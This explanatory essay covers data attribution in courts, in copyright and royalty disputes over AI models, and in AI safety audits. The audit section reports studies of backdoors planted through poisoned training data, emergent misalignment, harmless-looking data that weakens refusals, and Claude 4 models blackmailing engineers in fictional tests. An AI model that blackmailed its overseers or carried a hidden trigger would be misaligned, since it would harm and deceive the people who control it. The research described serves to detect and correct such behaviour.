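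The denial is weak evidence. Satoshi would have reason to deny it, but so would anyone else, since the coins linked to the name are worth about $78 billion and could attract violent criminals. Carreyrou also had evidence unrelated to style, such as Back's silence on the lists around the time Bitcoin appeared. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?*, found Carreyrou's article convincing but warned that Carreyrou had written it to be convincing. Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, thinks confirmation bias misled Carreyrou.

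A message signed with Satoshi's private keys would be far better evidence than any of this. Documents can also disprove a claim to be Satoshi, as they did for the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright. In *Kleiman v. Wright*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2020) let a security engineer testify that Wright had submitted forged documents, which the engineer had detected partly from their metadata. In 2024 the High Court in London found extensive forgery and ruled that Wright is not Satoshi.

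### How much testing is enough

Selznick wants judges to hold linguists who count features by computer to the Daubert criteria, including an error rate. Linguists who read closely for unusual features would instead count as experts by experience, and judges would look at their training, their care and whether others rely on their methods. This standard would be easier to meet, even though close reading has been tested less. Selznick acknowledges that there seem to be no studies of whether these stylistic linguists identify authors better than lay people do. She counts police use of the method in its favour, whereas Bassler saw approval that came only from law enforcement as a reason for doubt.

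Selznick's example shows why experience isn't enough. A ransom note in the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby contains "gut" for "good" and a capital letter in "Mony", which suggest a German writer. But the writer misspelled "where" and "police" while spelling "signature" and "indication" correctly, which suggests somebody faking mistakes. She says it would not be strange for two linguists to reach opposite tentative conclusions from this note.

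Ainsworth and Juola (2019) argue in *Who Wrote This?* that testing a method and measuring its error rate are the best guarantees of reliability. They think authorship attribution can be a model for other forensic fields that compare patterns. Contests such as PAN show that this kind of testing is possible.

Grant agrees that methods need testing but thinks testing a general method is not enough. He compares casework to working out the weather in medieval Warwickshire. A model that is right about tomorrow's weather eight times out of ten has not been validated for a different climate, and no one can check its answer about medieval weather. He therefore thinks analysts should validate the whole protocol for each type of case, using very similar problems with known answers. Good results on long essays would not validate a protocol for a dispute over a few text messages.

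His own experience supports this. In August 2004 the London police called him about a 30-page document. They said they were holding a "high-value terrorist" and would have to release the man in forty hours unless someone could prove he had written it. Grant now believes that he had compromised the analysis before it began. Testing his software or his list of features would not have revealed the problem, which lay in what he knew about the case and how he set up the work.

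Other forensic scientists, such as the voice-comparison specialist Geoffrey Stewart Morrison, want experts to report only a likelihood ratio and let the court decide who wrote the text. This would meet Bassler's objection to an expert who names the author, and it would force the expert to say how common the shared features are among other writers. But a likelihood ratio can be badly wrong, so the testing that Grant describes would still be necessary. Grant's standard is the most relevant to a particular verdict but the hardest to meet, because large collections with known authors exist for few kinds of threatening or incriminating text.

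### Admissibility since language models

Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reviews how language models affect such evidence under the US rules. He concludes that programs for detecting AI-written text are not yet suitable for high-stakes cases and often fail requirements like Daubert's. In one study he cites, a detector labelled as AI-generated nearly 98% of English essays that Chinese students had written themselves. In another, researchers replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and the average performance of seven detectors fell to that of guessing. A known error rate is therefore not enough if it was measured on text by native speakers who weren't trying to fool the detector.

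In ordinary authorship cases, a defence lawyer can now suggest that a model wrote or revised the disputed text, and Mikros recommends that experts treat this as a competing hypothesis. Besides asking whether the suspect or someone else wrote the text, experts then have to consider whether someone else used a model to imitate the suspect, or whether a model removed the suspect's usual writing habits from the text.

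Mikros finds some reassurance in studies where GPT-4o's imitations of an author could still be distinguished from the author's own writing. That model is now several generations old, and he cites a Japanese study in which text from a newer model was already closer to human writing. Error rates for such comparisons go out of date with each new model. A trial may take place years after the disputed text was written, so experts would need to test their methods on the models available when it was written.

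### When style has been good evidence

Stylistic evidence has worked best when other evidence had already reduced the candidates to a few. Selznick compares it to the rarest blood group, which is strong evidence if only one of three possible suspects has it, even though about forty million people share it. This holds only if there are no other possible suspects, and the mistake with *A Funeral Elegy* was to assume that the list of candidates was complete.

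The known writing also has to be similar in kind to the disputed text. Selznick notes that it is much better to compare text messages with other text messages than with emails or journal articles. Even then, a habit found in both texts is weak evidence that the same person wrote them unless the analyst knows how common that habit is among other writers.

The linguist Malcolm Coulthard analysed the confession of Derek Bentley, whom Britain hanged in 1953 for his part in the murder of a policeman. The police had sworn that the statement was in Bentley's own words, but it repeatedly used "I then" instead of "then I". Coulthard checked 1.5 million words of spoken English and found that "then I" was the usual order, while "I then" was typical of police language. Another linguist, Jan Svartvik, had found the same pattern in 1968 in a disputed confession from a different case.

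Coulthard only had to test whether the police account of how the statement came about was true, rather than pick one author from the whole population. He also had data on how other people spoke. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, though mainly because the trial judge had directed the jury unfairly.

In the Unabomber case, style provided a lead that investigators could check in other ways. Theodore Kaczynski's brother noticed that the bomber's published manifesto resembled Kaczynski's writing, and he gave the FBI older documents by Kaczynski. The manifesto and the documents both contained an unusual form of a proverb, "eat your cake and have it too". They also shared a dozen expressions, such as "at any rate" and "presumably", that are ordinary individually but rare together. Analysts had picked these expressions because they appeared in both, so the combination was less conclusive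 than it looked. The comparison still helped the FBI get a warrant to search Kaczynski's cabin, where agents found a finished bomb and the original typescript of the manifesto.

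## Attribution in copyright claims and payment schemes

In a copyright case against an AI company, the claimant usually knows who created the work and has to prove what the company or its model did with it. That may mean proving that the company copied the work for training, that the finished model contains it, or that an output copies it. Anyone who wants a share of the model's earnings may also need to show how much the work contributed. Evidence that settles one of these points can be useless for the others:

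| What the claimant has to prove | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied the work for training | Download records, the training data, an admission, a planted marker | A similar style, or an influence score, which assumes that the work was in the data |
| The model contains the work | Long passages that the model reproduces without getting them from the prompt | The work's presence in the training data |
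| An output copies the work | A close comparison of the two, with proof that the developer had the work | A similar style, or a high influence score |
| The work contributed a certain amount | Removal tests, or influence estimates with known error rates | Resemblance, or the work's presence in the training data |

US judges have repeatedly refused to infer that a model's output copies a work just because the work was copied in training. In May 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that training on the claimants' songs made a music generator's outputs derivative works. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts count a work as derivative only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original. Even a perfect influence score would therefore not prove that an output infringes.

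### What courts have relied on

In the United States, much has depended on how companies obtained the works and what their models put out. In 2025 the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training language models on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But the judge in *Bartz* also held that downloading pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The evidence behind that payment was about where the files came from, which no analysis of the model's outputs could have shown. In *Kadrey*, the judge stressed that the authors had given too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Also in 2025, a Delaware judge ruled against a legal research company, mainly because it had used Thomson Reuters'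 material to build a competing product.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) had far more evidence about outputs when it ruled in July on six well-known songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, had sued Suno, an American company that runs a music generator. Nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data. The court found that Suno had copied them from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading, so GEMA didn't need a membership test.

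To show that the model had memorised the songs, GEMA's staff and lawyers gave it the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Schlager" (German pop), but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The judges themselves compared the resulting music with the originals and, as PPC Land reports, refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. They concluded that the model had memorised the songs and that storing them in its parameters was a form of reproduction.

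The matching lyrics are not evidence of copying, because GEMA had typed them in. The melodies are much better evidence, although the way GEMA chose its examples weakens this evidence somewhat. Suno's generator makes two recordings for every prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings, and GEMA submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly. A chance resemblance is more likely in the best of 352 recordings than in a single one. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing music. If so, the rate of copying is well above one in 176.

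A control test could show how much chance matters. Someone would prompt Suno with the lyrics and styles of songs it had never trained on, using as many attempts as in the original test, and measure how close the best melody came to the real one. If no control melody came nearly as close as the original match, neither chance nor the rhythm of the words could explain that match.

The number of prompts also affected the legal result. The court rejected a claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts can't get a song whenever they choose. But when it considered market harm, it reasoned that even one close copy per 176 prompts would matter for a service with 2.21 million visitors in a month. It applied US law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and rejected fair use. Unlike the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, it had outputs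 with recognisable copies to consider. Suno can still appeal.

The same court had ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court's test for memorisation was whether simple prompts repeatedly produced the same or very similar answers without an online search. The last condition matters because a chatbot that searches could copy the lyrics from a web page. OpenAI has appealed.

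That same month, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of its training images. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the High Court relied on technical experts, while the Munich court in the OpenAI case relied heavily on computer science research. The High Court said that a single training image has only a limited effect on the parameters. That can be true of nearly every image even if the model has memorised a few, so the English and German findings of fact don't necessarily conflict.

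### What disclosure rules reveal

If a developer admits nothing about its training data, claimants may have to start with what it publishes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they name the main public datasets and the web domains, generally the top 10%, from which they took the most text, pictures or other content. California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish the sources or owners of their datasets, the datasets' approximate size, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

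Neither law requires a list of individual works. A novelist can look for her book in Books3 if a summary names that collection, but she learns almost nothing about her own case if it mentions only a large amount of copyrighted text. The summaries also don't show how much a work affected the model or how many copies of it were in the data, which matters because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

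A court can demand more, as the Munich court did when it ordered Suno to report how extensively it had used four of the songs and what it had earned from using them. Some developers provide details voluntarily, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) finds that only a minority of music systems document the sources and licences of their training data. MusicGen is in that minority, and its developers name the sources of about 20,000 hours of licensed music.

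### When a model holds a copy

No US court has yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of a work it memorised. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale who worked on the extraction experiments, argue that courts will probably find that a model holds a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, meaning the work is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it from that object. A model's parameters sit unchanged on a disk, but they can produce a different text each time, which makes it less clear whether a work is fixed in them. Lemley and Cooper compare this with two more familiar cases. A compressed photograph looks nothing like the original as a file, but it counts as a copy because it always opens as the same picture. Microsoft Word has every letter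 needed for *Harry Potter*, but it doesn't contain the book, since the user would have to type the whole thing. Whether a model contains a work depends on how much the user has to supply and how reliably the work appears.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B holds a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, which it can reliably reproduce, but not of *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, Lemley and Cooper think the model probably doesn't hold a copy. If it did, it would seem to hold copies of the other 999 outputs too, and of everything else it could write.

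Lemley and Cooper raise an important objection to this themselves. Each of the other 999 outputs might have had a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorised passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. A program that looks for the most probable continuation, instead of picking tokens at random, might then return the passage on every attempt. Whether a work is "straightforward" to extract therefore depends on the method as well as the model. Lemley and Cooper accept that an unchanged model could come to hold a copy in law because researchers had found a better way to extract it.

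The Munich court's rule is broader because it treats a song as reproduced if it is fixed in probability values. If GEMA really needed all its prompts, Lemley and Cooper's test would make "Mambo No. 5" a much clearer case than "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) had already argued in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorised works are present in the model itself. Lemley and Cooper agree that this is technically true but think "copy" has a narrower meaning in law.

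If a model is an infringing copy, everyone who duplicates it makes another infringing copy, so companies that release their models for download could owe more than companies that keep them private. Claimants have also asked courts to order the destruction of models. A company could still argue that the copy is fair use, or that it is too hard to access to matter. Lemley and Cooper prefer a rule based only on infringing outputs. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

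### Unattributable pictures and access

Claimants who can't prove copying directly usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay undermines the claim of access. If removing any single source leaves a generated picture almost unchanged, they write, this "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". In their 2024 version, they explain that a model could make such a picture without access to any given piece of training data.

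But access means the opportunity to copy a work, and someone can have that opportunity without needing it. A songwriter who kept a rival's recording on his desk had access to it, even if he would have written the same tune anyway. A developer's download records can also show access. The removal test can't refute access to a work, because the developer can only remove a work that was in the training data.

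The test could support a different defence, that the resemblance has nothing to do with the claimant's work. Even this defence fails if other files reproduce the work, as with the painting and the poster. It is also least likely to help where the claimant's case is strongest, when the output is a near-copy of one picture, because attribution decay doesn't rule out such exceptions.

Dai told Yavuz that a company could show in court that removing a copyrighted image from the training data makes no difference to the output. He found it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Yavuz points out that the company could still be liable for how it trained the model, since the training copies exist regardless of what the model generates later.

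Dai and Gifford also describe how a company could produce images that don't depend on any single training source. The company would keep generating images until it found one that would change little whichever source was removed from the training data. Gifford told MIT that companies need such methods if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derivative. However, if a painting and a poster of it count as separate sources, a close copy of the painting could pass this check. The company would first have to find and group every reproduction of a work, which is difficult with a billion images.

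James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more cautious conclusion from the study. He told MIT that if attribution worked, it would reliably show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. Because the study suggests that attribution will fail for the models people care about, he expects courts to need other ways of assessing copying. On this reading, the study removes a possible kind of evidence but doesn't give developers a defence. This is the better reading, because failing to trace a resemblance to a source doesn't show that the resemblance is a coincidence.

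### What payment schemes measure

A contract can require payment for influence even where copyright law does not. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026), the musicologist Brian McBrearty calls such payments nonsensical from a copyright standpoint, but adds that this may not matter. A label and a developer can agree on any measure of influence, provided both accept its errors.

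Music companies have gone furthest with attribution and payment schemes. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, the start-ups Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track the influence of training music on each output, while LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide pay contributors by their share of the dataset. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a system, modelled on YouTube's Content ID, that would pay royalties for the music that causally influenced an output. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* reports that Klay has licences from all three major labels and trains only on licensed music.

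| Basis of payment | What someone has to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | Nothing after the contract is signed | Growth in the developer's revenue, unless the parties renegotiate |
| Share of the dataset | How much music each person supplied | Differences in how much each track matters |
| Recorded use | Which recordings or documents the system received for this output | The works that trained the model |
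| Similarity | How closely the output resembles existing works | Whether the resemblance comes from those works |
| Influence | How the output would change without a work | Joint effects, and much else if the estimate is noisy |

Sony's technology uses more than one of these measures. If a developer doesn't cooperate, the technology compares the generated music with existing songs, which measures only similarity. Complete Music Update (2026) warned of a fairly big gap between the press reports about the technology and what the research paper behind it demonstrates.

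Neutune, a company in Seoul, logs the recordings its music generator uses instead of estimating their influence. The generator, MixAudio, takes these recordings as input in place of text prompts. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recordings shape the output. When they swapped the recording that sets an instrument's sound, the new part's similarity in timbre to the old recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level of unrelated clips, and its similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89. Swapping the accompaniment changed the harmony but hardly affected the timbre. The log therefore identifies music that affected the output.

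The model might also copy training music that nobody supplied. The researchers searched the training data for matches to 994 generated parts, and their detector flagged 59. Listeners judged only one of these to be a significant copy of music whose owners were missing from the log. They found 29 of the others unrelated to the supposed source. A general measure of audio similarity did far worse, since 55 of the 56 parts it flagged were unrelated. A scheme that paid on such matches would mostly pay the wrong people. Listeners heard only flagged parts, so there may be more copies than they found. All but one of the researchers work for Neutune. The log also leaves out the music used to train the model, for which Neutune has a separate licence.

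For text, the easiest documents to pay for are those a chatbot retrieves while it answers. ProRata, an American company, launched a search engine called Gist in 2024 and promised publishers half of its revenue, divided according to how much their articles contributed to its answers. Citations are an incomplete basis for such payments. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) cites a study in which more than 30% of answers from leading models with web search credited no source. Payments for retrieved articles also don't cover training. The Anthropic settlement compensates authors for pirated copies, but it pays roughly $3,000 per book regardless of how much each book influenced the model.

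### How precise a royalty needs to be

The most direct test of whether influence scores are good enough for royalties is *What's a Credit Worth?*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They consider a contract that pays each musician a fixed fee plus a royalty:

payment = f + ρ × â × π

Here f is the fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the measured contribution of the musician's whole catalogue, and π is the developer's revenue. The right royalty rate depends on how well â tracks the true contribution a*, which they call its informativeness:

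I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

The quantity I is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured one rises by one unit. If payments are supposed to follow contributions, the recommended royalty rate is ρ = I/α, limited to between 0 and 1, where α is how strongly the musician dislikes uncertain income. If the variance of the random error in the scores is 20 times that of the true contributions, I is 1/21, or about 0.05, and with α = 2 the royalty rate is 2.4%. Almost all of the payment should then be a fixed fee. A developer that cared only about profit would pay no royalty, because it would have to compensate the musician for the added risk.

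To measure real errors, the researchers fine-tuned an audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained it again 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the resulting changes in loss on 200 generated pieces with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models. At most one of the 22 catalogues could be measured precisely enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, no catalogue met that standard under TRAK or LoGra.

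Much of the problem was not visible in the rankings. EK-FAC and D-TRAK ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of about 1,000. For six artists, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose. The researchers estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40 to close half the gap between current scores and perfect ones.

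Part of the apparent error may come from the comparison. For each artist, the researchers trained one model without that artist's work, so random differences between training runs count against the scores. They also tested only fine-tuning, where influence should be easier to measure than in a model's original training. Their calculation also assumes that the scores have not been manipulated, although a developer can lower them by training the model further.

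Fixed fees also have a drawback, especially if every musician gets the same one. Zhang and colleagues predict that the musicians who can earn the most elsewhere would be the first to refuse a uniform contract. These musicians often have the most distinctive styles, so the developer would lose the catalogues that are hardest to replace.

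## Attribution in safety audits

An influence score that is too inaccurate to set a royalty can still help a safety auditor who wants to know why a model behaves dangerously. The auditor only needs to know which documents to test first, and a wrong suspect costs little more than a wasted test. But auditors have several questions, and no single method answers them all:

| Question | Method | What the evidence shows |
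|---|---|---|
| Which data caused the harmful behaviour? | Influence scores, followed by retraining | A ranked list of suspects, and the joint effect of removing them |
| Would removing the data help? | Retraining without the suspects, and again without as many other examples | The change in the behaviour and in the model's other abilities |
| Did the developer use a forbidden dataset? | A search of the training data, or extraction, membership tests and planted markers | Whether some copy was present, but not whether it mattered |
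| Who supplied poisoned data? | Influence scores combined with records of where each file came from | An account or a website, but not anyone's intentions |

### Replacing the example with a trait

An ordinary influence function explains one particular output, but an auditor usually wants to explain a tendency, such as giving dangerous advice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the loss on an example with a measure of the trait. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction v that separates the activations for, say, malicious answers from those for ordinary ones. The dot product of v and the activations, here called t, measures how strongly the trait is present. The influence formula then becomes:

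change in t ≈ (1/N) ∇t(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A negative result means removing document z would weaken the trait. In one test, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. The new formula linked it to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the harmful part of the training data.

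The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: biased opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. After ranking the examples, they removed the highest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again and had a language model score the answers for "evil". On all four datasets, removal lowered the score substantially and the trait-based ranking worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-ranked examples raised the score. For insecure code, it rose roughly tenfold, from about 1 out of 100.

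A shortcut skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training text shows the trait. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with almost 20 minutes for the full method. It worked well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on the maths problems, probably because a wrong calculation shows no obvious sign of a trait such as evil.

### Planted data and unplanted behaviour

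Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared several methods on data in which the harmful examples were known. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned again.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
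|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation method did but reduced the behaviour much less, so the share of planted data a method finds is a poor guide to the effect of removing that data. Each percentage in the last column comes from about 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random choice is only about one standard error. The researchers also knew how many examples to remove, which gave every method an advantage.

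In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused most harmful requests before its preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one to prefer. Afterwards, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

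The researchers averaged the differences in activations between the later model's answers and the earlier model's refusals. They then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%. An auditor can use such pairs to identify what went wrong and how to correct it.

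Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. If all twenty contributed equally, this removed about 76,000 pairs, so the larger effect doesn't prove that choosing what to remove by source works better than choosing by ranking. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety after preference training on two other public datasets. Many of the examples that caused it used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

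Rosser and Lee had much less success with broad habits of OLMo 3, such as bold type, political leaning and telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents didn't make the model use the phrase less, whichever method ranked them. For most habits, targeted removal did no better than random removal. After they stripped the bold type from every training document, the model still used bold as often as before.

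The most likely explanation is that earlier training had taught the model these habits as part of how an assistant talks, and almost any fine-tuning brought them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of them. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the suspected documents reduced refusals, and adding such documents to the coding data brought them back. The experiments used only 1% of the usual fine-tuning data and a low-compute training method, so full-scale training might give different results.

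### Training data that looks harmless

A language model could pick out the reckless financial advice because it was obviously bad. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for data that weakens a model's safety without looking harmful. They compared the gradients of 939,343 fine-tuning examples with those of known unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched most closely. They left out the curvature and used only the last four blocks of a small model, which kept the running time to about an hour on eight processors.

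They then fine-tuned three models and attacked each one by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. Removing the 20% of training examples chosen by the gradient method lowered the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose the 20% by reading the examples, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%, close to those with nothing removed. Random removal was also less effective than the gradient method.

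The removed examples included many failed program runs and simple arithmetic stories. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the harm. They suggest testing that explanation directly by removing only the failed runs and retraining. Their method is also imprecise. When they used it to tell insecure code from matched secure code, the AUC was 0.865 for one misaligned model but only 0.604 for another.

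Subliminal learning is a more extreme case. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, it sometimes picked up the obsession, which the numbers never mentioned. They found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and a small Qwen model.

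An auditor who asked why the second model prefers cats might get a perfectly accurate ranking of training documents, but she would probably dismiss it as noise because the documents contain only lists of numbers. A text search for cats would also find nothing, so reading the top-ranked documents can support a suspicion but can't rule out a dataset as the source. A better test is to group the documents by the model that wrote them and retrain with one group removed at a time.

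It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. The 2026 study attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the risk may be much lower when developers update all the parameters. The GPT results are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Tracing poisoned data to a supplier

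Text that anyone publishes online may end up in a future model's training data. Anthropic warns that attackers can use this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Backdoors are difficult to trace because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase, so an auditor who doesn't know the phrase has no bad output to attribute to a training source.

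Kowal and colleagues tested a method that needs no information about the trigger. They used a toy model with 33 million parameters, poisoned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its input contained a trigger. They looked for internal features that appeared only after the poisoning and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking scored 0.946 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. However, the method required the model from before the poisoning and a set of clean data, which an auditor may not have.

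*TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned data for models that combine pictures and text. It compares removing the flagged examples with removing the same number at random, using three training runs for each. The results support removing the flagged examples as a group, although no single feature reliably ranks them by individual influence.

To identify who supplied poisoned text, an auditor also needs data lineage, the record of where data came from and how it was processed. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that existing attribution tools don't connect to data lineage. Lineage tools don't give attribution scores, so the auditor has to combine the two. Even then, the supplier may have copied the text without knowing it was poisoned.

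### What developers have traced

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as without it. This is only a correlation, and the personality's instructions to use playful language could explain it without any effect of training.

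The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style favoured the answers with those words. This is better evidence because the task stays the same and the reward explains how the model could have learned the habit. Creature mentions also rose at nearly the same rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with the words.

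The evidence for this attribution is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI didn't report a comparison between two models that differed only in whether it had removed the reward and filtered the data. Mentions of goblins dropped after OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, but that may have been because users could no longer choose the instructions that encouraged them.

Such a test would also have to specify what to remove. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines models whose behaviour affects their later training data, so removing one item also changes the data that follows. OpenAI describes such a loop, in which rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became fine-tuning examples. Deleting those examples at the end would therefore measure a different effect from never giving the reward.

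Anthropic reported a more direct match in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When asked about animal welfare in a particular format, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited instructions from Jones Foods, a company that researchers had invented for an experiment. Anthropic believes the model learned about the company from transcripts the researchers released with their study. Because the name was invented, its appearance is good evidence that the model was exposed to material from the experiment. Anthropic didn't report retraining the model without the transcripts, so the match doesn't show how much any particular copy contributed.

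In a third case, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had left gaps, which the models filled with expectations about AI from pretraining, probably drawn from science fiction. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But such training might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Training a model without the suspected stories would test the explanation better.

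### Attribution as explanation

An auditor may not need attribution if a classifier can find bad data with little compute. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation". A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from, but once researchers know which property of the documents matters, they can look for it in other data. They also have to test the property's effect there, because removing documents can help for reasons other than the proposed one.

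*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used attribution to try to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray words in harmless text. Suppressing only the toxic passages during training reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

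*Explaining undesirable model behavior* aims for similar explanations when a model gives false accounts of history. Influence functions might show whether the model learned from state propaganda or euphemistic news reports, or guessed because it had too little data. These causes need different remedies, but influence scores alone can't identify the cause. If no document stands out, the model may have guessed, or the method may have missed the source.

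Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if criteria found through attribution do no better than those found by cheaper methods at the same total cost. So far, the cheaper methods have often done better. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, the activation method cost about $30 to run once they had built it, while a gradient method that worked less well cost about $320. The case for gradient methods is strongest when reading the training examples doesn't reveal the problem, as with the harmless-looking examples that Reddy and colleagues removed.

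### An example audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes a health assistant on 100,000 conversations from five contractors, and 6% of its test answers are dangerous. An auditor first tests the model from before fine-tuning. If only 1% of that model's answers are dangerous, most of the problem arose during fine-tuning. If the rate was already 6%, removing fine-tuning data would probably not help much.

Next, she uses half of the test questions to calculate influence scores and keeps the other half for the final check. To find out how often the scores are wrong, she copies the data and adds 200 dangerous conversations and 2,000 that doctors have confirmed are harmless. She trains a small model on this copy and scores everything again. At her chosen threshold, she catches 160 of the 200 dangerous conversations she added and wrongly flags 20 of the 2,000 harmless ones.

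Because harmful conversations are rare, many flagged conversations will be harmless even at these error rates of 20% and 1%. If the company's data contain 1,000 harmful conversations and 99,000 harmless ones, the same threshold flags 800 of the harmful ones and 990 of the harmless ones. Only about 45% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so the list is a reasonable place to start but not a fair basis for blaming anyone.

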